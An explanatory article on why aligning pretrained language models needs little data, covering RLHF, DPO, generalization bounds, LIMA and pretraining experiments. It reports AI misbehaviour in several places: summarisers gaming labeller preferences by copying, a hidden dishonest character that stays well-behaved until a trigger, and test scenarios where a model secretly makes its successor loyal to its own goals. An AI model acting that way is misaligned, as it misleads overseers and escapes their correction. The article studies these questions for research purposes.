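# Pretraining and the data efficiency of language-model alignment

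## Base models, preference data and the question of data efficiency

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and code. Post-training is all the later training, on demonstrations, preferences or rewards. It turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions and follows instructions. Alignment here means getting the model to behave as people want, and most of that work happens in post-training.

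Post-training can teach a model with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) a new way of answering from only a few hundred thousand judgements about which answers are better. The usual explanation is that the model already learned most of what it needs during pretraining. That may well be right, but it is too vague to investigate with an experiment or a theorem, and making it precise requires some technical concepts.

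### One prompt, from pretraining to preferences

A base model is a language model after pretraining on text and before any training on instructions or preferences. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard pretraining loss as the sum of −log P(next token | earlier tokens) over a text. The loss is low when the network gave high probability to the token that came next, regardless of whether the continuation is helpful.

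Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how the text would continue on a random web page. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by post-training GPT-3, began its answer with "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

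*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers got from one to the other. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations, which were good answers to about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. A demonstration for the Moon prompt would be a couple of plain sentences suitable for a small child. Labellers then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label saying which response is preferred. A pair for the Moon prompt might have the plain answer marked above the lecture on relativity. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that labellers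 favour. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and reinforcement learning increased the reward of its answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, so prompting alone accounted for part of the difference.

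The labels behind this result are rankings of four to nine answers per prompt. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of between 200,000 and 1.2 million. But pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as though they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. The number of independent judgements is probably closer to 33,000.

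### The Bradley-Terry model and DPO

Training a reward model requires some link between rewards and choices. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the reward. If the plain Moon answer has a reward 1 higher than the lecture, the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller picks it; if the reward is 3 higher, the chance is 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The formula also allows for disagreement between labellers, which is necessary because InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

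Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the goal of RLHF, which is to maximise expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the trained model π and a reference model π_ref. The reference model is the fixed starting model against which preference training measures change. It is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, though some theoretical work takes the base model itself. This maximisation has an exact solution:

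π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The factor Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Since Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, and only the probabilities under the two models remain. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is the average over all pairs of

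−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) )

With β = 0.1, the loss on the Moon pair starts at log 2, or 0.69, because π and π_ref are identical before training and the expression inside σ is zero. If training makes the plain answer ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the lecture one-tenth as probable, the expression inside σ rises to 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49.

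Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, call that inner expression the reward margin and count a pair as correctly learnt when the margin is positive. Their error rate is the share of new pairs whose margin is not positive. This definition is convenient for theorems, but it measures ranking relative to the reference model, not what the model writes. If the lecture was a thousand times as probable as the plain answer before the training just described, it is still ten times as probable afterwards, so a child would still mostly get the lecture even though the pair counts as learnt.

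In the exact solution above, preference training multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor, so a response with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. The base model's coverage is how much probability it already gives to good responses.

Current pipelines combine all these methods. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is all public. The models are pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, go through two shorter stages of further text training, and are then trained with demonstrations, DPO and reinforcement learning. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on a variant of DPO that weights tokens individually, uses 209,000 pairs from the preference set for Olmo 3 Instruct. It reports that these are 80% of the set, so the full set has about 260,000 pairs. A single training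 run on the 209,000 pairs takes about 40 GPU-hours.

### Eighteen trillion comparisons

Whether 260,000 pairs is few depends on how many examples the learner needs, and statistical learning theory has a standard way to define that number. Let H be the set of rules the learner can choose from, where a rule takes a prompt with two responses and predicts which response a labeller will prefer. Each setting of a model's weights gives one such rule. A rule's training error is the share of training pairs it gets wrong, and its true error is the share it would get wrong among all pairs from the same source. Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples that suffices for a stated error with a stated probability.

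For a finite H, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, derive it in two moves. Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result on averages of independent quantities, shows that for one rule fixed in advance the training error on n examples differs from the true error by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). There are |H| rules, so the probability that this happens to any of them is at most |H| times as large. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for n gives

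n = (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule in H has a training error within ε of its true error.

A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 1.28 × 10^11 bits of weights. H therefore contains 2^(1.28 × 10^11) rules, and ln|H| is about 8.9 × 10^10. For ε = δ = 0.05, the term ln(2/δ) is only 3.7, which is negligible. Dividing by 2ε² = 0.005 gives about 1.8 × 10^13 (18 trillion) comparisons. This is more than the 15 trillion tokens that Ji and colleagues report for the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model of the same size, and nearly 70 million times the size of the Olmo 3 preference set.

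The formula can also be solved for ε, the guaranteed maximum gap between training and true error. With 260,000 pairs, ε is roughly 413. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning too weak to be informative. For preference pairs, even a guaranteed error of at most 50% would be worthless, because coin-flipping achieves it. Real reward models generalize far better than this bound guarantees. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth, and accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the fifth.

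Realisability is the assumption that the true rule belongs to H, the set of rules the learner can choose from. If some rule in H makes no errors, the textbook requirement drops to ln(|H|/δ)/ε, which is still 1.8 trillion comparisons. But no rule is free of error on noisy human labels, so theorems about preference learning usually apply realisability to the reward function instead.

### Why the starting point has to enter

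The formula gives a number of labels that is enough for any data source and any rule the learner picks. Real training can need far fewer, so none of this shows that aligning a large model takes trillions of labels.

The formula doesn't account for pretraining. |H| counts every setting of the weights that the number format allows, and this count is the same for a network with random weights as for one trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, so the formula gives eighteen trillion for both. If pretraining is why alignment takes little data, the bound can't express that explanation or be used to test it.

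The guarantee also has to hold for the worst rules in H. Neural networks are often flexible enough to fit randomly labelled training data, as Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. Such a network has some weight settings that fit its training data perfectly but fail on new data, and others that fit equally well and succeed on new data. Counting the rules in H does not distinguish between them. In practice, training tends to find settings that succeed. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one rule over others that fit the same data.

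Some such bias is unavoidable. The no-free-lunch theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning* applies to any algorithm that learns yes-or-no labels from fewer than half of the possible inputs. For every such algorithm, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly but on which the algorithm has, with probability at least 1/7, an error of 1/8 or more. A learner that succeeds from few examples therefore does so because its bias fits the task.

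Lotfi and colleagues use a bound that has a place for this. Before looking at the data, one gives every rule h a prior probability P(h). With n independent examples, the true error of h is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most its training error plus

√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

If the prior P gives all rules equal weight, P(h) = 1/|H| and the bound again requires a hopelessly large number of preference pairs. It can require far fewer if the prior favours rules close to the pretrained model and preference training ends at one of them. The prior can be based on the pretrained weights as long as they were fixed before the preference pairs were drawn. The same bound can be applied to short programs that describe the adaptation.

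A large parameter count does not by itself rule out non-vacuous generalization bounds. Lotfi and colleagues obtained such bounds for language models with over 800 million parameters by compressing the models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) reached LLaMA2-70B by treating individual tokens as data, rather than whole documents as earlier work had. These results show that a prior can offset the size of a huge network, but they concern next-token prediction and leave open whether pretraining supplies the right prior for human preferences.

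### Three questions

Alignment uses little data compared with pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, which is under 1% of the 5.93 trillion used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter model. The difference in time is much smaller. Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, partly because they ran the post-training stages several times with different settings. Some post-training data is also not about behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 preference pairs, and about 270,000 of the demonstrations come from four collections of mathematics problems. Anything looks data-efficient next to trillions of tokens, so the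 comparison with pretraining is close to meaningless. It would be more informative to compare the pretrained model with an equally large network that has had no pretraining, or different pretraining, and gets the same labels.

Ji and colleagues give the standard argument that pretraining makes alignment data-efficient. It yields general representations of language and a better starting point, and it helps prevent overfitting on small datasets. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that the InstructGPT procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This is an early version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge and capabilities come from pretraining and that alignment mainly brings them out, which the LIMA experiment of 2023 made famous. But using little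 compute and data is weak evidence about what the training did. The network architecture or the training algorithm might supply much of the useful bias, or the rule being taught might be easy to learn. "Use short words for a six-year-old" does not sound like something any reasonable learner would need trillions of examples to learn. The stages of training are also less distinct than they were. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later text training of Olmo 3's base model to prepare it for post-training. Such a model is no longer strictly a base model, and if it then aligns quickly, the cause may be the instruction data rather than ordinary text.

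Pretraining could be the reason alignment needs little data even if nobody knows which property of the pretrained model is responsible, but a theorem has to assume one. One candidate is compressed information. The pretrained model may contain so much of the wanted behaviour that a short description of the change is enough. Another is usable features. An embedding is the vector by which a model represents a text internally, here usually the last hidden state, and a simple rule on top of good embeddings has far fewer parameters to learn than the whole network. A stronger version is the cluster assumption, that embeddings fall into tight groups within which the preferred answer is the same. If requests to explain the Moon landing, volcanoes and magnets to a small child all lie close together, a few labels could settle the style of answer for all of them. A third candidate, coverage, concerns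 what the model already writes. If plain answers appear often enough among its samples, training only has to make them more frequent. Finally, the model may have learnt latent characters from the many kinds of people who wrote its training text, including someone who is good at talking to six-year-olds, and feedback would then mainly select which character answers.

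## How much data alignment takes

These candidates would all explain why alignment needs little data, so we should first check that it does. The amount needed depends on the kind of data, because a model learns far more from a thousand demonstrations than from a thousand preference pairs, each of which records only a single judgement.

### One thousand demonstrations

The best-known alignment result from a small dataset used only demonstrations, with no preference pairs or reinforcement learning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 of the demonstrations from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the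 remaining 200 in the even tone of a helpful assistant.

The figure of 1,000 understates the human effort. For Stack Exchange, the researchers picked the highest-scoring questions in each community, kept only answers with a score of at least 10, and removed any that were too short, too long or written in the first person. Users' votes thus provided some of the human judgment that came from paid labellers for InstructGPT. The researchers also used 50 further prompts to choose by hand which saved version of the model to keep.

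Crowd workers then compared the answers of the new model, also called LIMA, with those of the April 2023 versions of other models on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 demonstrations. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, they found 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 that failed to do what the prompt asked.

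Zhou and colleagues read this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which their paper introduced. In their version, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it which range of formats to use with people. As a corollary, they argued that a rather small set of examples is enough if alignment is mostly about style.

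Experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA supported the same conclusion. When the researchers increased the number of Stack Exchange demonstrations up to sixteenfold, ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers stayed level. Quality mattered more, since 2,000 filtered demonstrations scored half a point higher than 2,000 unfiltered ones on a six-point scale. A small addition also had a large effect when it filled a gap in the training data. LIMA's original training set had no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test chats. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46.

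LIMA did less well at refusing harmful requests. Its training set had 13 examples of such refusals, and it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When one prompt described a plan to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug and gave dosing guidelines.

The evidence for the hypothesis was also narrow. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an online critique, objects that the researchers released no benchmark tests and never said how good a model must be to count as "sufficiently" tuned. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that few-example results, including those that align a model by prompt alone, show that simple methods work to some degree but not how much of alignment is superficial.

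### What improves after the format

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks on which a test can score answers objectively. They took base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families and trained them on growing numbers of demonstrations for one task at a time: 100, 500, 1,000 and so on until the training set ran out. They found that scores roughly followed the curve

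P = a · D^(1/b)

where P is the score in per cent, D is the number of demonstrations, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and task. The larger b is, the less extra data helps. The table gives the fits for Llama 3 8B. The last column follows from b, and it is a relative gain, so a 35% gain on a score of 40 brings it to 54.

| Task | Demonstrations available | a | b | Gain from ten times the data |
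|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7,500 | 19.47 | 7.66 | 35% |
| Questions that require chaining two facts | 2,700 | 11.54 | 7.77 | 34% |
| Instructions, training set with many constraints | 5,000 | 31.06 | 11.90 | 21% |
| Instructions, general training set | 15,000 | 30.94 | 21.12 | 12% |
| Coding | 10,000 | 27.14 | 23.43 | 10% |

For mathematics, the fitted curve gives a score of 36% with 100 demonstrations, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with all 7,500. Reaching 80% would take about 50,000 if the trend continued. It can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%. Each curve is also based on so few dataset sizes that it is hard to distinguish a power law from another slowly flattening curve. The fits can be inaccurate too. For two-fact questions, the curve gives 28% at 1,000 demonstrations, but the researchers measured 36% in a separate comparison, on a test of only 100 questions.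 Still, the mathematics score clearly had not levelled off at 1,000 demonstrations. The coding score had come much closer to levelling off, which suggests that reasoning does not always need more data.

To compare directly with LIMA, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 mathematics demonstrations. The mathematics version solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA version 14.7%, but GPT-4o, judging with the prompt from the LIMA paper, preferred the LIMA version's answers on 84.4% of the problems. This is a reason to be careful with LIMA's own results, which all come from people or models judging open-ended answers, because such judges can prefer a pleasant, well-organised answer that is wrong.

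Raghavendra and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the mistakes on the mathematics problems and two-fact questions. Formatting errors fell with the first 100 demonstrations and then levelled off, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. So the corollary about small sets seems to hold for format but not for mathematics.

It is less clear whether the hypothesis itself is wrong. The model may have acquired a new ability to reason or become more reliable at using one it already had, and the curves look the same either way. To try to avoid this ambiguity, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* redefines the hypothesis in terms of the length of a program instead of a number of examples. School mathematics is also more a capability than a matter of behaving as people want, so someone who cares only about alignment in that narrower sense could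 accept all of these results and keep the hypothesis.

Knowledge is a harder case for it. The researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and trained the model on them. It then correctly answered 65% of direct questions about the events and 37% of questions that required one more step of reasoning. A version first trained on two-step reasoning about older facts reached 81% and 55%. Post-training can evidently add facts, and earlier post-training on reasoning makes the model better at using them.

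### Preference labels from people

Small numbers of human comparisons had worked before anyone tried them on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. The researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

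These robots started from random weights, so a low label count alone does not show that pretraining has helped. The robots had other advantages: they practised at length on their own, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of what they did, and their targets were simple, since the true scores of the robotics tasks were short formulas in distances, positions and speeds. Language models could have similar advantages, because the reward model can score any number of unlabelled answers and "be polite" may be an easy rule.

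*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a text. Five thousand such choices were enough to train the model to write in a happy or vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred its writing to the original model's 88% of the time for happy prose and 86% for descriptive prose. A model trained on 20,000 choices beat the one trained on 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time.

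Summarisation took more data, and the benefit of extra data was hard to measure. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 human choices beat the one trained on 15,000 in 79% of comparisons but lost to the one trained on 30,000 in 60% of them, which the researchers attributed to noise. The models trained on 60,000 choices also learnt to copy whole sentences from the source, which was not the aim. They did this 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred the copies to summaries written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, probably because copied sentences are accurate and easy to check. More labels of the same kind would probably have made the models copy more reliably, so the number of labels means little unless they measure the right thing.

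| Work | Starting model | Target | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Random weights | Simulated robotics | 700 comparisons per task |
| Christiano and colleagues | Random weights | Atari games | 5,500 comparisons per game |
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2 | Happy or descriptive style | 5,000 choices from four per style |
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2 | Summaries | Up to 60,000 choices from four per dataset |
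| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 | General instructions | Rankings for 33,207 prompts |

The starting models got much stronger from the top of this table to the bottom, but the label counts did not fall. The targets also became broader. About 80% of InstructGPT's ranking prompts came from customers, who could ask for anything, while labellers wrote 89% of its demonstration prompts. Most of the counts also show how many labels researchers chose to collect, which may be more than they needed. Ziegler and colleagues did look for the minimum on the style tasks, and found that results got worse with fewer than 5,000 labels.

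Even there, "enough" meant enough to please labellers. In a separate test, a sentiment classifier replaced the human, so the researchers knew the true reward exactly. A smaller GPT-2 then needed between 20,000 and 60,000 choices to do nearly as well as when trained directly on the classifier's score. A model can therefore get most of the way to a target with little data, even when it needs much more to get close to the best possible result.

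### Labels from models, and the mix of data

Recent open recipes use far more data than LIMA did. The one from *Alignment Pretraining* has 2,100 times as many demonstrations. Such totals are weak evidence of how much data a model needs, because models can now supply the labels at almost no cost. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used GPT-4o to produce training data for school mathematics and paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference label. At that price, labelling about 260,000 pairs, as many as the Olmo 3 set contains, would cost less than $300. People are more expensive even on easy comparisons. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 judgements of short clips took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and reading two long answers takes much longer than watching two clips.

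*Balancing the Budget* mainly examines how to divide a fixed number of examples between demonstrations and pairs. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, using budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples and five splits. They assumed that a demonstration and a pair cost the same. With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to use a larger share of pairs. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75%, so the mix alone can change the amount of data needed by a factor of four.

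Training without demonstrations worked poorly, especially in mathematics. Ten thousand preference pairs applied directly to the base model barely improved its score, but the score rose substantially when the researchers first spent a tenth of the budget on demonstrations. To find out why, they read 50 of the model's answers. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase even when the prompt told it to reason step by step, so DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model kept it near the wrong format. Weakening the penalty by lowering β helped slightly. Raghavendra, in a summary of this work and the earlier study of demonstrations, adds that preference training has a weaker signal per example. A few demonstrations teach the model the format, and the preference pairs can then teach it to get the answer right.

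### Throwing away most of the pairs

Much preference data is redundant or harmful. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 10% of UltraFeedback, a widely used set of scored model answers. These models scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, than models trained on the full set. In a second setup, the model kept generating new answers to compare, and training on a quarter of the new pairs gave a win rate of 48.5%, roughly 3 points higher than training on all of them. For two of the UltraFeedback versions they used, a reward model supplied the labels by scoring five candidate answers, and the best and worst formed a pair.

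Their method looks for pairs with a clear winner. An existing reward model scores both answers in every pair, and so does a small language model that has had DPO on a random sample of the data. The researchers convert each difference in score into a probability p that the label is right. If the two sources are independent, the combined probability is

p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

When both sources give 0.9, the result is 0.99, but when one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the result is 0.5 and the pair drops to the bottom of the list. The researchers argue that random label errors pull a model's learnt preferences towards zero, and that errors rarely flip a label when the difference in reward is large.

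Training on only the best tenth reduces training time and perhaps noise, but it doesn't show that collecting a tenth as many labels would have been enough. Picking the best tenth requires scoring the whole set first, using a reward model that other people trained on their own preference data.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, reduced the number of human labels. They trained a model of at most half a billion parameters on about 34,000 human-labelled pairs, 20% of a dialogue set from Anthropic, and used it to label the rest. They then trained a larger model on those labels, weighting each pair between 0 and 1 by how far apart the small model's scores were. The larger model beat ordinary DPO trained on all of the human labels. However, the researchers ran each experiment only once and used a reward model, not people,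 to judge the results. A reward model could well favour the predictable preferences that a small model picks up, so people might not see the same improvement. The method also still used about as many human labels as InstructGPT had ranking prompts.

### Cheap and expensive targets

Alignment takes little data for format, tone and simple instructions, where a few dozen to a few thousand examples have been enough. Mathematical reasoning takes more, since thousands of demonstrations still left plenty of room for improvement. It is doubtful that a small amount of data is enough for close judgements and rare cases, which matter more to alignment.

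Close judgements require many more labels than clear ones. Suppose labellers prefer one answer to another 90% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 12 independent labels are enough to identify the favourite with 95% probability. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, the same guarantee requires 738 labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, these preference rates correspond to reward differences of 2.2 and 0.2. A reward model combines evidence from many similar pairs, so it doesn't need hundreds of labels for each one, but close judgements are still harder to learn. Selecting clear pairs avoids this problem by leaving out the close ones, and a general chat benchmark might not reveal whether the model has become worse at judging them.

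Small datasets tend to miss rare cases. If one prompt in 10,000 raises a particular problem, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no example of it, while 260,000 prompts would contain about 26. Developers can write examples themselves, as Zhou and colleagues did with their 13 refusals, but only for the problems they foresee. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* argues that dishonesty could also go undetected. Dishonest people wrote some of the pretraining text, and a small set of good answers is consistent with a dishonest character who behaves well until some trigger appears. The argument doesn't show that such a character is likely, and the paper exempts RLHF from it. But more good answers to ordinary prompts would not rule the character out, because it would give the same answers.

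## What happens when the pretrained starting point is changed

To test whether pretraining is the reason alignment needs few labels, researchers must change the starting model while keeping the labels and later training the same. Such tests are rare because pretraining even one model is expensive. Some comparisons include a network with random weights, but they measure bits of information rather than labels. Most researchers have instead added a stage to pretraining, changed part of the pretraining text, or skipped post-training to see what a base model can already do.

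### Preference-model pretraining

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, asked whether a reward model needs fewer human comparisons if it is first trained on other people's preferences. They added this stage, called preference-model pretraining, between ordinary pretraining and training on the labels of interest.

They started with language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 400 billion tokens. They then built 8.3 million preference pairs from public websites. Of these, 5.8 million are pairs of Stack Exchange answers to the same question, ranked by upvotes and by whether the questioner accepted them. Another 1.1 million are pairs of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. The remaining 1.4 million compare a Wikipedia passage before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism.

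Before training, the researchers turned every ranking into two simpler comparisons. If the plain Moon answer beat the lecture on relativity, the model has to score the plain answer higher when it is labelled "good" than when it is labelled "bad", and the lecture higher when it is labelled "bad". Compared with training on the ranking itself, this raises final accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 target pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers suspect that a model that has learnt one site's detailed ranking must unlearn much of it when the next task ranks things differently.

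In the last step, they trained each model on a small number of comparisons for a target task, with and without the extra stage. The targets were human rankings of summaries, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, and five sets of moral judgements. With 500 comparisons, the extra stage clearly improved average accuracy for models above roughly a billion parameters and did nothing for smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the large models still gained, but less. Data from each of the three websites helped on a variety of targets, including some with no obvious similarity to the website.

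Overlap between the practice data and the targets could explain part of the gain. Askell and colleagues left out a Reddit forum where people judge one another's conduct because it overlapped with one of the moral datasets, but similarity between the remaining data and the targets still mattered. When they replaced the worse comment in each Reddit pair with model-written text, transfer improved considerably on the continuation test, whose wrong answers are also written by models. The same change gave mixed results on the moral datasets, which contain no model-written text.

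Another control separated the preferences from the text. Ordinary next-token prediction on the better texts alone worked about as well as skipping the stage. Training on the preferences alone helped when target labels were very scarce, but did worse than skipping the stage once there were more. Only training on both helped consistently, possibly because a model trained on preferences alone picks up trivial cues such as length.

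The most tightly controlled result comes from an artificial task. The researchers put 676 two-letter symbols in a random order, pretrained preference models on increasingly scrambled versions of that order, and then trained all of them on the original. The more scrambled the pretraining order, the more labels the model needed, and past a certain point it did worse than a model that skipped this pretraining. The target labels were the same throughout, so the difference must have come from the starting point.

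This is good evidence that a suitable starting point reduces the number of labels needed. It is weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining, because every model in the language experiments had already been pretrained. The extra stage also used 8.3 million human judgements, more than 16,000 for each of the 500 pairs in the smallest test, so it replaced expensive preference labels with cheap ones. Model size must also be part of the explanation, since models below a billion parameters gained nothing from the extra stage at 500 pairs.

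### Feedback during pretraining

Ordinary pretraining text also contains material that people don't want a model to imitate. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to address this from the start of pretraining. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, with three separate aims: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal details such as phone numbers, and following the standard style guide for Python code. Automatic tools scored every sentence or line of the training text, so nobody had to label data for the experiment itself.

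The best of their methods overall, conditional training, puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each segment according to its score. The model still learns from the bad segments, but as continuations of the "bad" marker. When it generates text, the researchers give it the "good" marker. Its samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with standard pretraining. Deleting the worst documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it damaged the model's general abilities more than any other method.

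To test whether timing mattered, Korbak and colleagues took models that had completed half or nine-tenths of standard pretraining and applied the feedback methods only to the rest. Every run used the same text in the same order. Models produced about one personal detail per 770 characters with feedback from the start, one per 560 with feedback only in the second half, and one per 430 with feedback only in the last tenth. The early-feedback model was also harder to attack. An automated search for bad prompts needed ten rounds to make it leak as much as the fine-tuned model did after one.

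More ordinary pretraining before the feedback was associated with worse behaviour afterwards, which fits poorly with the idea that alignment comes mostly from pretraining. A model can learn bad behaviour from ordinary text and then have to unlearn it. However, the runs with later feedback also had less of it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback. The models were also tiny, and unlearning might be easier or harder in larger ones.

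### Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to the test described at the start, because it changes the pretraining text and gives every model the same demonstrations and DPO pairs. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They trained one model on the unmodified text. For a second model, they removed most discussion of AI with a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the web text. They trained two more on the full text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. In further versions, they added the synthetic documents only near the end of this training.

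The test consists of 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one of them, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for 2,671 scenarios and held back the other 1,503. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. In the tests after post-training, the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

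| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training | Base model, held-back scenarios | After post-training, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.7 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 31.3 |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad AI behaviour added throughout | 50.8 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 14.5 |
| Bad AI behaviour added in the last billion tokens | 73.5 | 42.6 | 67.9 | 38.1 |
| Good AI behaviour added throughout | 9.2 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
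| Good AI behaviour added in the last billion tokens | 0.9 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 8.7 |

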